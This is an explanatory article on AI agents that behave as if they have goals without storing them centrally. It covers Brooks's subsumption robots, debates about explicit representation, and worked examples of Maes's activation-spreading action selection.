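# Goals in agents that have no central goal representation

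## What does it mean for an agent to have no central goal representation?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. People usually describe an agent by its goal, such as reaching a charger or winning a game. Some agents contain a central goal representation, a state in one place that specifies what the agent should achieve and that the rest of the agent uses to choose actions. Other agents behave as if they had a goal but contain no such state. Researchers have deliberately built several families of these agents, including robots made of parallel layers, blackboard systems (independent specialist programs sharing one data store) and programs made of many small processes called codelets.

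Suppose a robot has to travel along a wall, staying about half a metre away from it. A classical planner would store a goal sentence such as "the robot is at the far end of the wall and half a metre from it", along with a list of possible actions and their effects. It would search for a sequence of actions that made the sentence true, then carry it out. Maes's *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* describes a much simpler wall-following robot by Maja Matarić. One module steers the robot towards the wall when the distance is above a threshold, and another steers it away when the distance is below a threshold. Neither module is designed to follow walls by itself, but the robot follows them reliably because of how the two reactions and the wall interact.

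If an engineer gives the planner a new sentence, "the robot is at the door", the same search produces a different trip. Matarić's two modules have no place to store such a sentence. The engineer could change their numerical thresholds, but no setting would send the robot to the door.

A household thermostat falls between these two. It compares the thermometer reading with a set point, say 20 degrees, which anyone can change by turning a dial, and it switches the heating on when the reading is lower. But it doesn't search for ways to warm the room. Switching on the heating is its only response to the cold, and if the boiler is broken it will keep signalling the boiler indefinitely. The set point also doesn't specify where the temperature should be 20 degrees. It applies to the living room only because the sensor hangs there. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the thermostat will keep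 the air around the sensor at 20 degrees while the room goes cold.

### Three distinctions that people run together

The claim that an agent "has no goal inside" can mean at least three things.

Having no central goal representation can mean that an agent's goal is implicit. An explicit goal is stored in a state that the agent can read, compare with the world and replace without rebuilding the mechanism that pursues it. An implicit goal is an outcome that a mechanism tends to bring about even though none of its states specifies that outcome. For example, a thermostat's set point is an explicit goal, while wall-following is an implicit goal in a robot that has no state specifying it.

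It can also mean that the goal is spread out. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) distinguishes three ways of storing information. In local storage, each item has its own physical carrier. In distributed storage, a pattern across many units carries the item. In superpositional storage, the same units carry several items at once, as the connection weights of a neural network do. A goal could be distributed and still explicit if the agent can read the whole pattern and swap it for another. Superposition makes swapping much harder, since changing one item is likely to disturb others stored in the same units.

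It can also mean that no single component chooses the action. Arbitration is the process that settles which of several competing components controls behaviour at a given moment, and it may be a scheduler, a fixed wiring diagram or a lottery. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that the lack of a central controller is what really sets apart the layered robots of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which Brooks had advertised as doing without representation. On Müller's reading, they contain about as much representation as traditional systems do, and one of them even builds a map.

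People came to treat an explicit goal, a single storage place and a single chooser as one idea because the traditional design combined them. In that design, as Maes describes it, the perception system, the planner and the inference engine all communicate through one central representation, which holds the system's beliefs, desires and intentions. Critics therefore tended to reject all three ideas together. The table lists them separately for a typical member of each family.

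| Design | How it works | Is the goal explicit? | Where is it? | What chooses the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | It searches for a sequence of actions that would make a stored goal sentence true. | Yes | In one place | One search procedure |
| Thermostat | It compares a temperature reading with a set point and switches the heating on or off. | Yes | In one place | One switch |
| Layered robot (subsumption architecture) | Parallel layers each link sensing to action, and newer layers can override older ones. | Mostly not | Across the wiring of the layers | Many layers, with fixed rules for overriding |
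| Blackboard system | Independent specialists, called knowledge sources, read and write partial solutions in a shared data store. | Partly | Some in the shared store, some in the specialists | Many specialists propose, and usually a scheduler picks |
| Codelet program | Small pieces of code, each with one minor job, run in a random order with weighted odds. | Mostly not | Across the pool of codelets and their odds | Repeated weighted draws |

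The middle entries are approximate. A designer can write a goal sentence on a blackboard, for example, so some blackboard systems will look more like planners than others do. Maes's own networks belong near the layered robot. They consist of competence modules, each of which can perform one action and has preconditions, effects and an activation level. The modules pass activation to one another, which determines which of them acts.

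Codelet programs are probably the least familiar design here. Douglas Hofstadter's research group built such programs, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, crediting the point to Hofstadter, wrote of activity that "isn't from the outset 'for' anything" until some larger process uses it in a modest role. This claim is stronger than saying that the goal is spread out, since a division of labour also spreads a goal out but gives each worker a share of it from the start.

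### When is information explicit?

In the 1990 paper *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued against the obvious test for an explicit goal, which is to look inside the system for a sentence that states it. By Steiner's account, Kirsh traces our intuitions about explicitness to printed language. A printed word has a definite location, keeps its meaning when it moves to another sentence, has a determinate meaning, and can be understood without translation by a reader who knows the language. The first three properties belong to the word itself, while the fourth also depends on the reader. Kirsh gives the fourth priority: "Explicitness really concerns how quickly information can be accessed", or otherwise put to use.

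Kirsh therefore restates the intuitions as conditions on processing. The system must be able to separate a symbol easily from its neighbours, and identifying the symbol and its meaning must be trivial. The system must also be able to read the symbol in constant time (roughly, a fixed number of steps), and the symbol must fit within the attention span of whatever operates on it. Finally, what a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it starts in constant time.

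On Kirsh's account, a target temperature is less explicit the more calculation the thermostat needs to obtain it. If the thermostat's memory contains the number 20 and its sensor measures in Celsius, it can compare the two in one step. If its memory contains 68, in Fahrenheit, it has to convert first. If its memory contains only a monthly heating budget, a gas price and a weather forecast, a target may still follow from those figures, but the thermostat has to calculate it, so the target is even less explicit. Explicitness is also relative to the system that reads the memory. A clever enough engineer might see the target in the budget at a glance, but that would not make it explicit for the thermostat.

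Steiner objects that Kirsh, and others who took the same approach, explain how accessible information is to a system, when the question was whether the information is present. A state in a module sealed off from the rest of a system can drive behaviour, yet it would fail a test for explicitness based on ease and variety of use. The test also does not clearly distinguish information that a system could use now from information that it is using now. Steiner proposes that a content is explicit when a distinct physical structure occurs whose function is to carry it. The structure may share parts with other structures, as long as it does not coincide completely with any of them.

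The point about sealed modules matters for the designs in the table because layered robots have many sealed-off states. It is probably best to say which component a state is explicit for. A distance threshold can be explicit for the module that compares it with the sonar reading but inaccessible to the rest of the robot. The difference between usable and in use matters less here, because an engineer who wants to change a goal needs access to it whether or not the agent is using it at that moment.

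### The queen that came out early

The best-known example of a goal with no explicit representation comes from Dennett's 1977 review of *The Language of Thought*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's book arguing that thinking consists of operations on sentences in a mental language. Dennett had heard the designer of one chess program complain about a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet none of the rival program's layers of explicit representation contained a symbol with that content.

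The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out a reply from Fodor's side, that a system needs to represent a rule explicitly only if it consults the rule. The chess machine consults its representations of board positions but never consults a rule like "get the queen out early", so Fodor's theory never predicted that the machine would represent that rule. This reply rescues the theory, but it doesn't explain how the machine comes to bring its queen out early.

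Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, takes up that question and first sets aside an uninteresting possibility, that the program's text might not mention queens but the running machine builds the goal for itself. A rule to deploy the highest-rated piece available would do this, because early in the game that piece is the queen. Dennett presumably did not mean such a case, but it shows that people who look for goals by reading source code can miss one that appears in memory only when the program runs.

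In the interesting cases, the machine never builds a representation of the goal. In one such case, the tendency comes from the order of the program's steps. Cummins gives the simple example of a fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Once it is checking capacitors, its position in the sequence carries the information that the power is fine, although no record in memory does. Another example is a chess program that considers low-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only when it finds no acceptable move among them. The designer chose this order to keep the queen at home. But the scoring routine gives high scores to aggressive moves, which suit the middle game and are rare in the opening. Few moves by the low-rated pieces are therefore acceptable, and the program turns to the queen far too soon.

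The tendency to bring the queen out early can also depend partly on something outside the machine. Suppose a chess program uses tactics for seizing the centre of the board, and good opponents know how to counter them so that only the queen can protect the knights. The queen will come out early in game after game, although nothing in the program concerns queens. Cummins compares this with directions to a house that consist of left and right turns and use a parked car as a landmark. The directions lead to the right house without stating where it is, but they stop working if the car moves. Cummins says that bringing the queen out early is in fact "the opponent's goal".

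Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", so that the tendency is located in a single line. Cummins still denies that the machine believes it should bring the queen out. The programmer believed that, but the machine executes the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. It cannot use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or check it against evidence. So a tendency can be located in one line of code and still not be an explicit goal.

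Executing a rule and reasoning from a goal produce different behaviour. In Cummins's example, a novice wants the toaster to start, remembers that unplugged appliances do not start, and infers that the plug needs checking. An expert checks the plug whenever an appliance is dead. The expert is faster. The two also make different sorts of mistakes, because only the novice has to work out what to do. It seems to follow that the novice can use a new fact about appliances at once, while a system that only executes rules needs a new rule.

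Dennett later called this kind of built-in competence "tacit". In his scheme, as Spitzer (2016) explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, "implicit" covers only what follows logically from explicit representations, so an implicit goal, as defined above, will often be tacit in Dennett's vocabulary. The standard example is a pocket calculator, which adds correctly without looking up any rule of arithmetic. Spitzer argues that the circuitry is a genuine representation, because it carries information about how to add and has the function of carrying it, and would say the same of Brooks's robots. That may well be right for calculators, but it does not obviously help with the queen. Except in the version with the explicit instruction, nobody designed the rival program to bring its queen out early, so nothing in it has that function.

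### Locating, attributing and correcting a goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in new conditions but brings about an outcome other than the one its designer or trainer intended. The two outcomes coincided in training or testing.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* gives a simple example, a robot with a hand-written program that finds anything that appears blue and fires a laser at it. A security department might have built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, and it would do that job until somebody projected a blue hologram. According to the essay, it is a confusion to say that the robot has the goal of minimising blue, because the robot only executes a behaviour, even if the department that built it had a goal.

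Anyone dealing with such an agent faces three tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Locating a goal means finding the state or arrangement inside the agent that produces the outcome. Attributing a goal means saying that the agent has it, based on the agent's behaviour, internals or history. Correcting a goal means changing the agent so that it brings about the intended outcome instead.

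The chess designer successfully attributed a goal to a program that had no representation of it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) defends such attributions even for someone who has a program's complete code, because the program's current state is usually hard to observe and a full simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. McCarthy also expected attribution to help with repairs. A programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief, then read only enough code to find how the machine represents that belief and what caused it. This works when the attributed beliefs and goals are close to the structure the designer had in mind, which McCarthy thought likely. The goal attributed in the queen example is not close to that structure, so a programmer who searched the code for the faulty goal would not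 find it.

Behaviour is a poor guide to mechanism. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a maze-solver that may be running a systematic search or relying on good rules of thumb. In a comment on the post, a reader objects that two such solvers would behave differently on some maze, and match only on the mazes that somebody has tried. The objection is sound, and it makes attributing a mechanism harder. An observer who has watched only familiar mazes cannot tell which solver is at work, and the difference will matter on unfamiliar ones.

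Finding an agent's goal does not guarantee that changing it will correct the agent's behavior. Suppose a lamp under a thermostat heats the sensor, so the room stays too cold. An engineer can find the set point in seconds and turn it up to warm the room. But the original set point was correct, so the room will overheat once somebody moves the lamp.

A designer can correct an agent's behavior even when there is no goal to locate. The owner of the chess program that brings its queen out too early can keep the queen back by lowering the weight on aggression for the first dozen moves. If the habit comes from the way strong opponents reply, it may disappear against weak ones with no change to the program, so a designer who tested only against weak players would conclude that there was nothing to fix.

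## How does a layered robot pursue purposes that nobody stored in it?

In the late 1960s, researchers at SRI built Shakey, probably the best known of the early mobile robots. Shakey and the robots that followed it sensed their surroundings, built a model of them and passed the model to a planner, which worked out how to reach a goal that a person had supplied. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes these robots as extremely slow, even though they used the most powerful computers of the time and moved through rooms that engineers had simplified for them. Most of the computing went into perception and modelling, and little into planning or acting.

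Brooks, who worked at MIT, divided the work by level of competence instead. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) lists eight levels. The lowest is avoiding contact with objects. Above it come wandering, heading for distant places and building maps, and the highest is reasoning about how objects behave. An engineer builds and tests a complete control system for the lowest level, then adds a layer for the next level without altering what is already there. Brooks called the design a subsumption architecture because a newer layer can take over (subsume) the role of an older one while the older one keeps running. By 1986 he had built the lowest two layers and part of the next.

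### Machines, wires and timers

Each layer is a network of small modules. Each module is a finite state machine with a few variables of its own. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and simple rules determine which state comes next. Depending on its state, a module sends a message, changes one of its variables, tests a condition and branches, or waits for a message to arrive or a delay to end. No module that Brooks had written needed as many as sixteen states.

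The modules communicate only through wires that the designer lays out in advance. Each input line holds only the latest message, so a new message overwrites an unread one. Messages often get lost, and nothing confirms that they have arrived. The modules also share no memory, so a goal held in one module would be unavailable to the others unless a wire carried it to them.

A new layer influences an older one by sending messages over added wires, which either suppress a module's input or inhibit its output. A suppressing message replaces the module's usual input for a set time, and the module processes it as if it had come from the usual source. An inhibiting message blocks the module's output for a set time and puts nothing in its place. The module keeps running in both cases.

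In the 1986 version, the designer chose a fixed blocking period for each connection. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version in which a block lasts two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds on most of the robots. A layer therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control, and if it stops, the older layer's messages get through again almost immediately. Arbitration consists of these wires and timers. No component ranks the layers by importance while the robot is running, because the designer already did so when deciding where each wire should end.

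### Allen, module by module

Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, was about 17 inches across and 30 inches high, with a ring of twelve sonar sensors. A separate computer simulated its modules and communicated with the robot by radio.

The avoidance layer had six modules. Sonar discarded invalid readings and turned the rest into a map of obstacles centred on the robot. Collide sent a halt message whenever the map showed something dead ahead, whether or not the robot was moving. Feelforce treated each obstacle as pushing the robot away with a force that fell with the square of the distance, and added up the forces. If the total force was large enough, Runaway sent a command to move in its direction. Turn then rotated the robot on the spot and passed the rest of the command to Forward, which drove the robot the required distance unless a halt message stopped it. Turn ignored new commands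 until Forward had finished.

With only this layer running, Allen moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it almost anywhere, including through doorways and between rows of disk drives. It ran for several hours without hitting anything, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow.

The wandering layer added two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander produced a new random heading about every ten seconds. Avoid treated this heading as a pull, added it to the total push from Feelforce and sent the result to Turn, where it suppressed the commands from Runaway. Allen still dodged obstacles because the result included the push from Feelforce. Collide could also still stop the robot.

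The exploring layer added six more:

- Status reported whether the robot was moving and, after each movement, how far its wheels had taken it.
- Whenlook responded when the robot had been idle for a few seconds. It blocked wandering, so that the robot would stay put while it looked around, and reset Pathplan and Integrate.
- Look started the search for a corridor of free space and filtered out poor candidates.
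- Stereo was supposed to find corridors with a pair of television cameras. Brooks had not finished it, so he used a sonar-based finder instead, which usually picked the most distant point in the room.
- Integrate added up the robot's movements since it had last looked.
- Pathplan received the angle and distance of the chosen place and sent headings to Avoid, where they suppressed the random ones from Wander. It stopped when the total from Integrate was close to the target.

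When people walked in front of Allen, it made a detour but still reached the chosen place, even if it had to squeeze between obstacles. In a simulation with errors of up to 5 per cent in every turn and forward movement, the robot followed two corridors, ended up near its targets and went back to wandering.

### Adding up the forces

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how Allen got round an obstacle. Suppose that there is one obstacle 1 metre straight ahead and another 2 metres to the left. Write each force as a pair of numbers, with the forward part first and the leftward part second. The obstacle ahead pushes the robot backwards with a force of 1/1² = 1. The obstacle on the left pushes it to the right with a force of 1/2² = 0.25. Together they give

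(−1, 0) + (0, −0.25) = (−1, −0.25).

With only the avoidance layer, the robot backs away and drifts slightly to the right. If the wandering layer is added and Wander's heading happens to be straight ahead, with a pull of 0.5, the total becomes (−0.5, −0.25) and the robot still retreats. With a pull of 1.5, the total is (0.5, −0.25) and the robot moves forward at an angle of about 27 degrees to the right.

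Only Avoid computed this direction, and only for one move. Wander's heading was straight ahead, and the total from Feelforce pointed almost straight back. Suppose the robot travels 20 centimetres in the direction Avoid computed and the pull stays the same. The obstacle ahead is now closer and slightly to the left, so it pushes harder, and the new total is about (0.06, −0.39). The robot's next move is almost directly sideways. A series of such moves forms a path round the obstacle, though no module contains that path.

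The same sums can leave the robot stuck. With a single obstacle 1 metre ahead and a forward pull of exactly 1, the forces cancel. When faulty sonar readings put Allen's target on the far side of a wall, the robot usually stopped where the pull of the target and the push of the wall nearly balanced. Avoid ignored any force that would produce less than about a second of movement, so it sent no heading. After a few seconds, Whenlook started a search for another corridor, as it did whenever the robot stood still. No module had assessed whether the target was reachable, though someone watching would probably say that Allen had given up on one place and chosen another.

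### Herbert and the soda cans

Brooks's group next took on a more useful job with Herbert, a robot meant to wander around an office area, find empty soda cans on people's desks and bring them back to a known place. In 1987 Brooks planned to do this with about fourteen layers. The program that Jonathan Connell eventually wrote for Herbert differed from that plan. His report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, describes more than 40 independent behaviours running on 24 processors. The numbers of layers and behaviours are not directly comparable, since one layer can contain several modules, as Allen's did.

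According to Brooks, the modules that generated Herbert's behaviour did not communicate with one another. Each took its input from sensors and sent its output to an arbitration network, which drove the motors. The modules coordinated through the robot's body and its surroundings. A laser scanner located objects shaped like soda cans, and the module attached to it drove the robot until the arm was lined up with a can. When the arm's modules detected that the wheels had stopped turning, the arm began to search. It moved the hand until a can between the two fingers interrupted an infrared beam, which triggered a separate reflex that closed the hand. The arm then retracted.

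Herbert kept no record of which stage of the task it had reached, so if a person put a can in its hand, it would grasp the can and retract its arm as if it had found the can itself. Brooks presents this as an advantage because the robot could exploit lucky events and respond to sudden changes without first revising an expectation. But Herbert would presumably have done the same with a stapler, because its grasp reflex responded to anything that broke the beam.

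Connell demonstrated wall following, obstacle avoidance, real-time recognition of can-like objects, and a set of fifteen arm behaviours that found a can and picked it up. Brooks reports that the arm coped with many kinds of cluttered desktops. He doesn't say how often Herbert completed a whole trip from desk to collection point, so his account is better evidence that the parts worked than that the robot was reliable.

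### What Brooks claimed about goals

Brooks set out his position in "Intelligence without Representation", which circulated in 1987 and appeared in a journal in 1991. He wrote that each layer has an implicit purpose "(or goal if you insist)". No process, central or distributed, decides what the robot should do next by selecting from a store of explicit goals. The robot is a collection of competing behaviours, and only an observer attributes central control to it. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes Brooks: "There are no choices to be made." Brooks meant that the state of the world largely determines what the robot does.

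Squirt, a robot weighing about 50 grams whose whole program took up 1,300 bytes, is a good example. One layer moved it in a spiral until its light sensor registered darkness, where it stopped. Another compared the signals from two microphones to locate sounds. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, Squirt drove towards the source of the noise. When a timer ran out, the light sensor took over again, and if the new spot was bright, Squirt spiralled off to look for another dark one. As a result, it gradually moved towards the centre of activity in the building, although it had no measure of how close it was to that centre and no state that specified being there.

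In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks accepted that an observer can legitimately speak of a robot's goals even when the robot manipulates no symbols as it runs. He credited this point to Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, who began with a formal account of what an agent's states meant and compiled it into simple circuits, so that the account guided the design but did not appear in the finished machine. Brooks also corrected critics who thought he rejected every kind of internal representation. He accepted that a robot could contain partial models of the world, covering whatever a particular layer needed, but he rejected explicit representations of goals.

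### Did Allen have an explicit goal after all?

Allen's own exploring layer had an explicit goal by any reasonable standard, which is hard to reconcile with that rejection. Pathplan received an angle and a distance, which the 1986 paper calls a "goal specification". It compared this target with the movement recorded so far, sent out new headings when the robot strayed and stopped when the difference was small. In Brooks's later description, the exploring layer had to monitor the wheels and send down corrections because the avoidance layer kept pushing the robot off course. Each time Look sent another corridor, a new target replaced the old one without any rewiring.

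Pathplan used the angle and distance to set where the robot should stop, much as a thermostat uses its set point. Brooks might answer that the two numbers were only a partial model of the world, recording open space in a certain direction, but a record of open space doesn't make a robot go there.

The target was still far from a central goal representation, since only Pathplan used it. Avoid received a heading but not the destination, and Collide received nothing from Pathplan. The target also lasted only until the robot arrived or Whenlook reset the layer. It did not specify exploring, the purpose of the whole layer. Allen explored because Whenlook started a search whenever the robot was idle and because the corridor finder favoured distant points. To make Allen patrol one corridor forever, an engineer would have had to change those modules, since the next search would overwrite any target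 the engineer typed in.

So Brooks was right that no explicit goal governed the robot as a whole, but he overstated this if he meant that his robots contained no explicit goals. Müller thinks people assumed that intelligence needs representation because they already assumed that it needs central control. This explains why the overstatement was tempting, since a robot with no central controller could seem to have no representations even if one of its modules was steering by a stored target.

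### Kirsh's objection

Kirsh (1991) replied to Brooks's paper in the same journal volume, in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*. Kirsh took Brooks to be claiming that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. Having a concept here means being able to recognise a common property in different things and to combine it with other ideas in thought. Kirsh was not convinced that the approach would extend that far just because it had succeeded with insect-like behaviour.

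Kirsh conceded that if a designer tunes each module to the right cues and wires the modules together well, "the robot will behave as if it is choosing between many goals". It feeds, flees or wanders as its surroundings change, and the preferences among these activities are built into the switching network. He thought this works for what he called situation-determined behaviour, in which the cues available at each moment are enough to pick an acceptable action. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a piece either fits or does not, and one correct placement never spoils another, so the player does not need to look ahead.

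Making tea for guests, by contrast, requires the host to know how many people are coming, whether there are enough cups and how to stack everything to carry it safely to the parlour. The host can't see any of this by looking at the cup they are filling. Kirsh made the same point about taking advice, predicting other people and preparing for events that the senses can't detect.

Kirsh said that a robot of Brooks's type has a "refrigerator model" of desire. Like someone looking in a refrigerator, it takes whatever meets its strongest current need. Each need grows over time and falls when the robot satisfies it. A fixed order decides which need comes first when they conflict, so the robot puts hunger before thirst until it has eaten enough. Kirsh himself would give up a bowl of sludge at breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch. The voucher satisfies no present need, and its appeal depends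 on taste, comfort and diet as well as hunger. He argued that a creature cannot weigh its desires against one another or combine them in new ways unless it represents them separately.

Recovering from failure raises a similar problem. When the usual fixes don't work, a radio repairer reasons about what could be causing the fault. A network of finite state machines could in principle contain a suitable response to every fault, but it would need an enormous number of states, and a designer would have to work them all out beforehand. Kirsh said that such a designer has used concepts and "compiled his answer to hide the systematicity".

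### What Brooks could say in reply

When critics listed things his robots could not do, Brooks replied that he should be allowed to progress step by step, as researchers in the traditional school were. He argued that nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, and that it would be equally unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but Kirsh was objecting to Brooks's expectation that his approach would eventually solve the whole problem.

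Toto, a later robot by Matarić, is a better answer to Kirsh. As Toto moved about, a separate module allocated itself to each landmark the robot recognised, and modules for neighbouring landmarks became linked. A person could press a button on the robot to send it to a particular place. Activation then spread through the links from the module for that place, and at each landmark it directed the robot towards the next. No module held the whole route. Toto could therefore travel to places it could not currently sense, which Kirsh had listed as a difficult case. But it did so using a map and a destination that its user could change at will, which gave it more of what Brooks's critics said a robot would need.

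Brooks's group also went beyond fixed priorities. Brooks's *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors* describes Attila, a six-legged robot with 150 sensors. Its modules influenced one another through a system that Brooks modelled on hormones. Any module could raise the level of a condition such as "panic" or "drowsiness" on a scale from 0 to 15. By default the level fell by one unit every twelve seconds, so it took three minutes to fall from the maximum to zero. These levels made some behaviours more likely and others less likely. For example, after walking over rough ground, Attila was more likely to react "fearfully" when something touched its whiskers.

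Such a system can balance several needs at once, which a fixed order cannot. But it gives no weight to Kirsh's lunch voucher unless a designer has already linked vouchers to hunger. Brooks intended it for basic survival and movement, and expected higher-level behaviours to need other mechanisms. He thought the number of conditions had to stay fairly small because their interactions would otherwise become unwieldy. Although their rhetoric suggests a wider disagreement, Brooks and Kirsh both thought that simple switching could coordinate a few needs. They disagreed about whether more machinery of the same general kind could manage many needs, and none of these robots settled that question.

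### Candidate places for the goal

Some of the robot's goals are stored in its layers. Pathplan's target is the clearest case, since an engineer could point to the numbers that encode it. In most modules, an engineer could point only to a tendency to act in a certain way. The grasp reflex helped Herbert collect cans, but nothing in the reflex represented cans or collecting.

The wiring between the modules sets their priorities, which no module contains. Suppose an engineer reversed one connection in Allen, so that commands from Runaway suppressed those from Avoid. The modules would be unchanged, but whenever the repulsion computed from obstacles was strong enough to trigger Runaway, the robot would retreat instead of steering past them. It would probably never squeeze through a narrow gap to reach a target. An observer would say that it now cared more about safety than about getting to its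 target.

Part of what the robot achieves depends on its environment. When two people herded Allen through a doorway, the destination was their goal, much as the early queen move in Cummins's chess example was the opponent's goal. Herbert's arm relied on the robot usually being in front of a can when it stood still. The arm's modules would have behaved the same way in an office with no cans, but nobody would have said they were collecting cans.

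The remaining candidate for the source of the robot's purposes is its designer. Brooks requires a robot's method of selecting behaviours to meet the long-term goals "that the creature designer has for the creature", such as cleaning the floor. The designer's goal explains why the robot is wired as it is and provides a standard for judging whether it has failed. But it is a poor guide to what the robot will do, because the designer of a robot that spreads dirt around the room may also have wanted a clean floor.

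## Can modules serve stated goals when nothing chooses between them?

To make Allen pursue something new, an engineer had to change its modules or wiring. Pattie Maes wanted an agent that reacted as fast as a layered robot but could take a new goal while running. In *How to Do the Right Thing* (1989), she proposed a network of competence modules that raise and lower one another's activation until one has enough to act. No module plans a sequence of actions or decides which module goes next.

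Maes titled a related paper "Situated Agents Can Have Goals". A situated agent is in constant contact with its surroundings through sensors and motors, as Brooks's robots were. Maes (1991), in *Adaptive Action Selection*, divided earlier designs into planners, which were slow and driven entirely by goals, and reactive systems, which were fast but did not represent goals and could not predict the effects of their actions. She thought an agent could use a planner's information about what each action requires and what it changes, without searching as a planner does. She turned this information into links between modules, so that a goal could influence behaviour just by adding activation at certain points in the network. The strength of each goal could also vary from moment to moment, as hunger does.

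### Lists, links and energy

Every module has preconditions, which must all be true before it can act. It also has an add list of statements its action should make true, a delete list of statements its action should make false, and an activation level. In Maes's example, a robot's module for picking up a board requires a board within reach and an empty hand. Its add list contains "board in hand", and its delete list contains both preconditions.

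These lists determine how the modules are linked. A board must be in the hand to be sanded, and picking it up puts it there. The sanding module therefore has a predecessor link to the picking-up module, which has a successor link back to the sanding module. Putting the board down would take it out of the hand, so the sanding module also has a conflicter link to the putting-down module.

A module with a false precondition sends activation along its predecessor links, to modules that could make the precondition true. A module that is ready to act sends activation along its successor links, to modules that could act afterwards. Every module takes activation away from its conflicters.

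New energy enters the network from the current situation and from a list of goals, each with its own strength. A goal that the agent has already achieved and should keep, such as a sanded board, becomes a protected goal, which removes energy from any module that would undo it.

Tyrrell's doctoral thesis, *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993), gives the exact amounts and later tests the network severely. In the table, p is a statement such as "board in hand", g is the strength of a goal, and a is the sending module's activation in the previous cycle. The number m is the length of the receiving module's list, and n is the number of modules that have p on the same kind of list.

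| Source | Condition on p | List of the receiving module that contains p | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | True | Preconditions | +φ/(nm) |
| Goal | A goal not yet achieved | Add list | +γg/(nm) |
| Protected goal | A goal already achieved | Delete list | −δg/(nm) |
| Predecessor link | A false precondition of the sender | Add list | +a/(nm) |
| Successor link | False, and on the add list of a sender that is ready to act | Preconditions | +(φ/γ)a/(nm) |
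| Conflicter link | A true precondition of the sender | Delete list | −(δ/γ)a/(nm) |

The parameters φ, γ and δ apply to the whole network. They set the weight of the situation, of goals and of protected goals.

In each cycle, the program adds all these changes to a module's existing activation. It then rescales every module so that the average equals a constant, π. If there are N modules and module k has a total of T(k) before rescaling, its new activation is

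πN × T(k) / (sum of all the totals).

Finally, the program looks for modules that are ready to act and whose activation exceeds a threshold, θ. The one with the highest activation acts, and its activation returns to zero. If modules tie, the program picks one at random. If no module qualifies, the program lowers the threshold by 10 per cent and runs another cycle. The threshold returns to its original value once a module has acted.

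### Two cycles in a workshop

Suppose that a workshop robot has three modules:

- PICK UP requires the light to be on and the hand to be empty, and adds "board in hand".
- SAND requires the light to be on and the board to be in the hand, and adds "board sanded".
- SWEEP requires dust on the floor, and adds "floor clean".

The light is on, the hand is empty and there is dust on the floor. The only goal is "board sanded", with a strength of 1. Let φ = 20, γ = 40, π = 20 and θ = 20. Every activation starts at zero. No module here undoes another's preconditions, so δ has no effect.

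Two modules need the light and PICK UP has two preconditions, so PICK UP gets 20/(2 × 2) = 5 from the light. It gets another 20/(1 × 2) = 10 from the empty hand. SAND gets 5 from the light and 40 from the goal, while SWEEP gets 20 from the dust. The total is 80. The three modules should average 20, for a total of 60, so the program multiplies each number by 0.75.

| | PICK UP | SAND | SWEEP | Threshold |
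|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1: from the situation and the goal | 15 | 45 | 20 | |
| Cycle 1: after rescaling | 11.25 | 33.75 | 15 | 20 |
| Cycle 2: left over from cycle 1 | 11.25 | 33.75 | 15 | |
| Cycle 2: from the situation and the goal | 15 | 45 | 20 | |
| Cycle 2: from links | 33.75 | 2.81 | 0 | |
| Cycle 2: after rescaling | 20.4 | 27.7 | 11.9 | 18 |

After the first cycle, only SAND is above the threshold, but it can't act because the robot isn't holding the board. In the second cycle, SAND passes its activation back to PICK UP, which overtakes SWEEP and clears the lowered threshold, so the robot picks up the board. SAND can then act and still receives activation from the goal, so the robot sands the board next and sweeps afterwards.

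This looks like a plan, though the program stored no sequence of actions. PICK UP isn't connected to the goal and gets its advantage from SAND.

### Switching the goal off

If the robot starts again with the goal's strength set to zero, the first cycle gives PICK UP 15, SAND 5 and SWEEP 20. Rescaling turns these into 22.5, 7.5 and 30. PICK UP and SWEEP are both above the threshold, but SWEEP is higher, so the robot sweeps first.

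But the robot keeps going after the dust is gone. PICK UP is then the only module ready to act, so the robot picks up the board. That makes SAND ready, and the robot sands the board. The situation supplies energy whether or not there is a goal, so the robot performs the same three actions as before, but in a different order. Someone who saw only the sanded board could not tell whether the robot had been given the goal of sanding it.

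The goal makes a difference when time is short or when actions interfere with one another. If the workshop closed after two actions, only the robot with the goal would have sanded the board. To find out whether the stated goal matters, an observer has to set up a case where the order of actions affects the outcome.

### Priorities that mention no goal

The robot's behaviour can also change while the goal stays the same. With the goal back at full strength, lowering the threshold from 20 to 14 makes the robot sweep first, because SWEEP has 15 after the first cycle and activation has not yet flowed back from SAND to PICK UP. Raising φ from 20 to 80 has the same effect, because the rescaled activations are then 18 for PICK UP, 18 for SAND and 24 for SWEEP.

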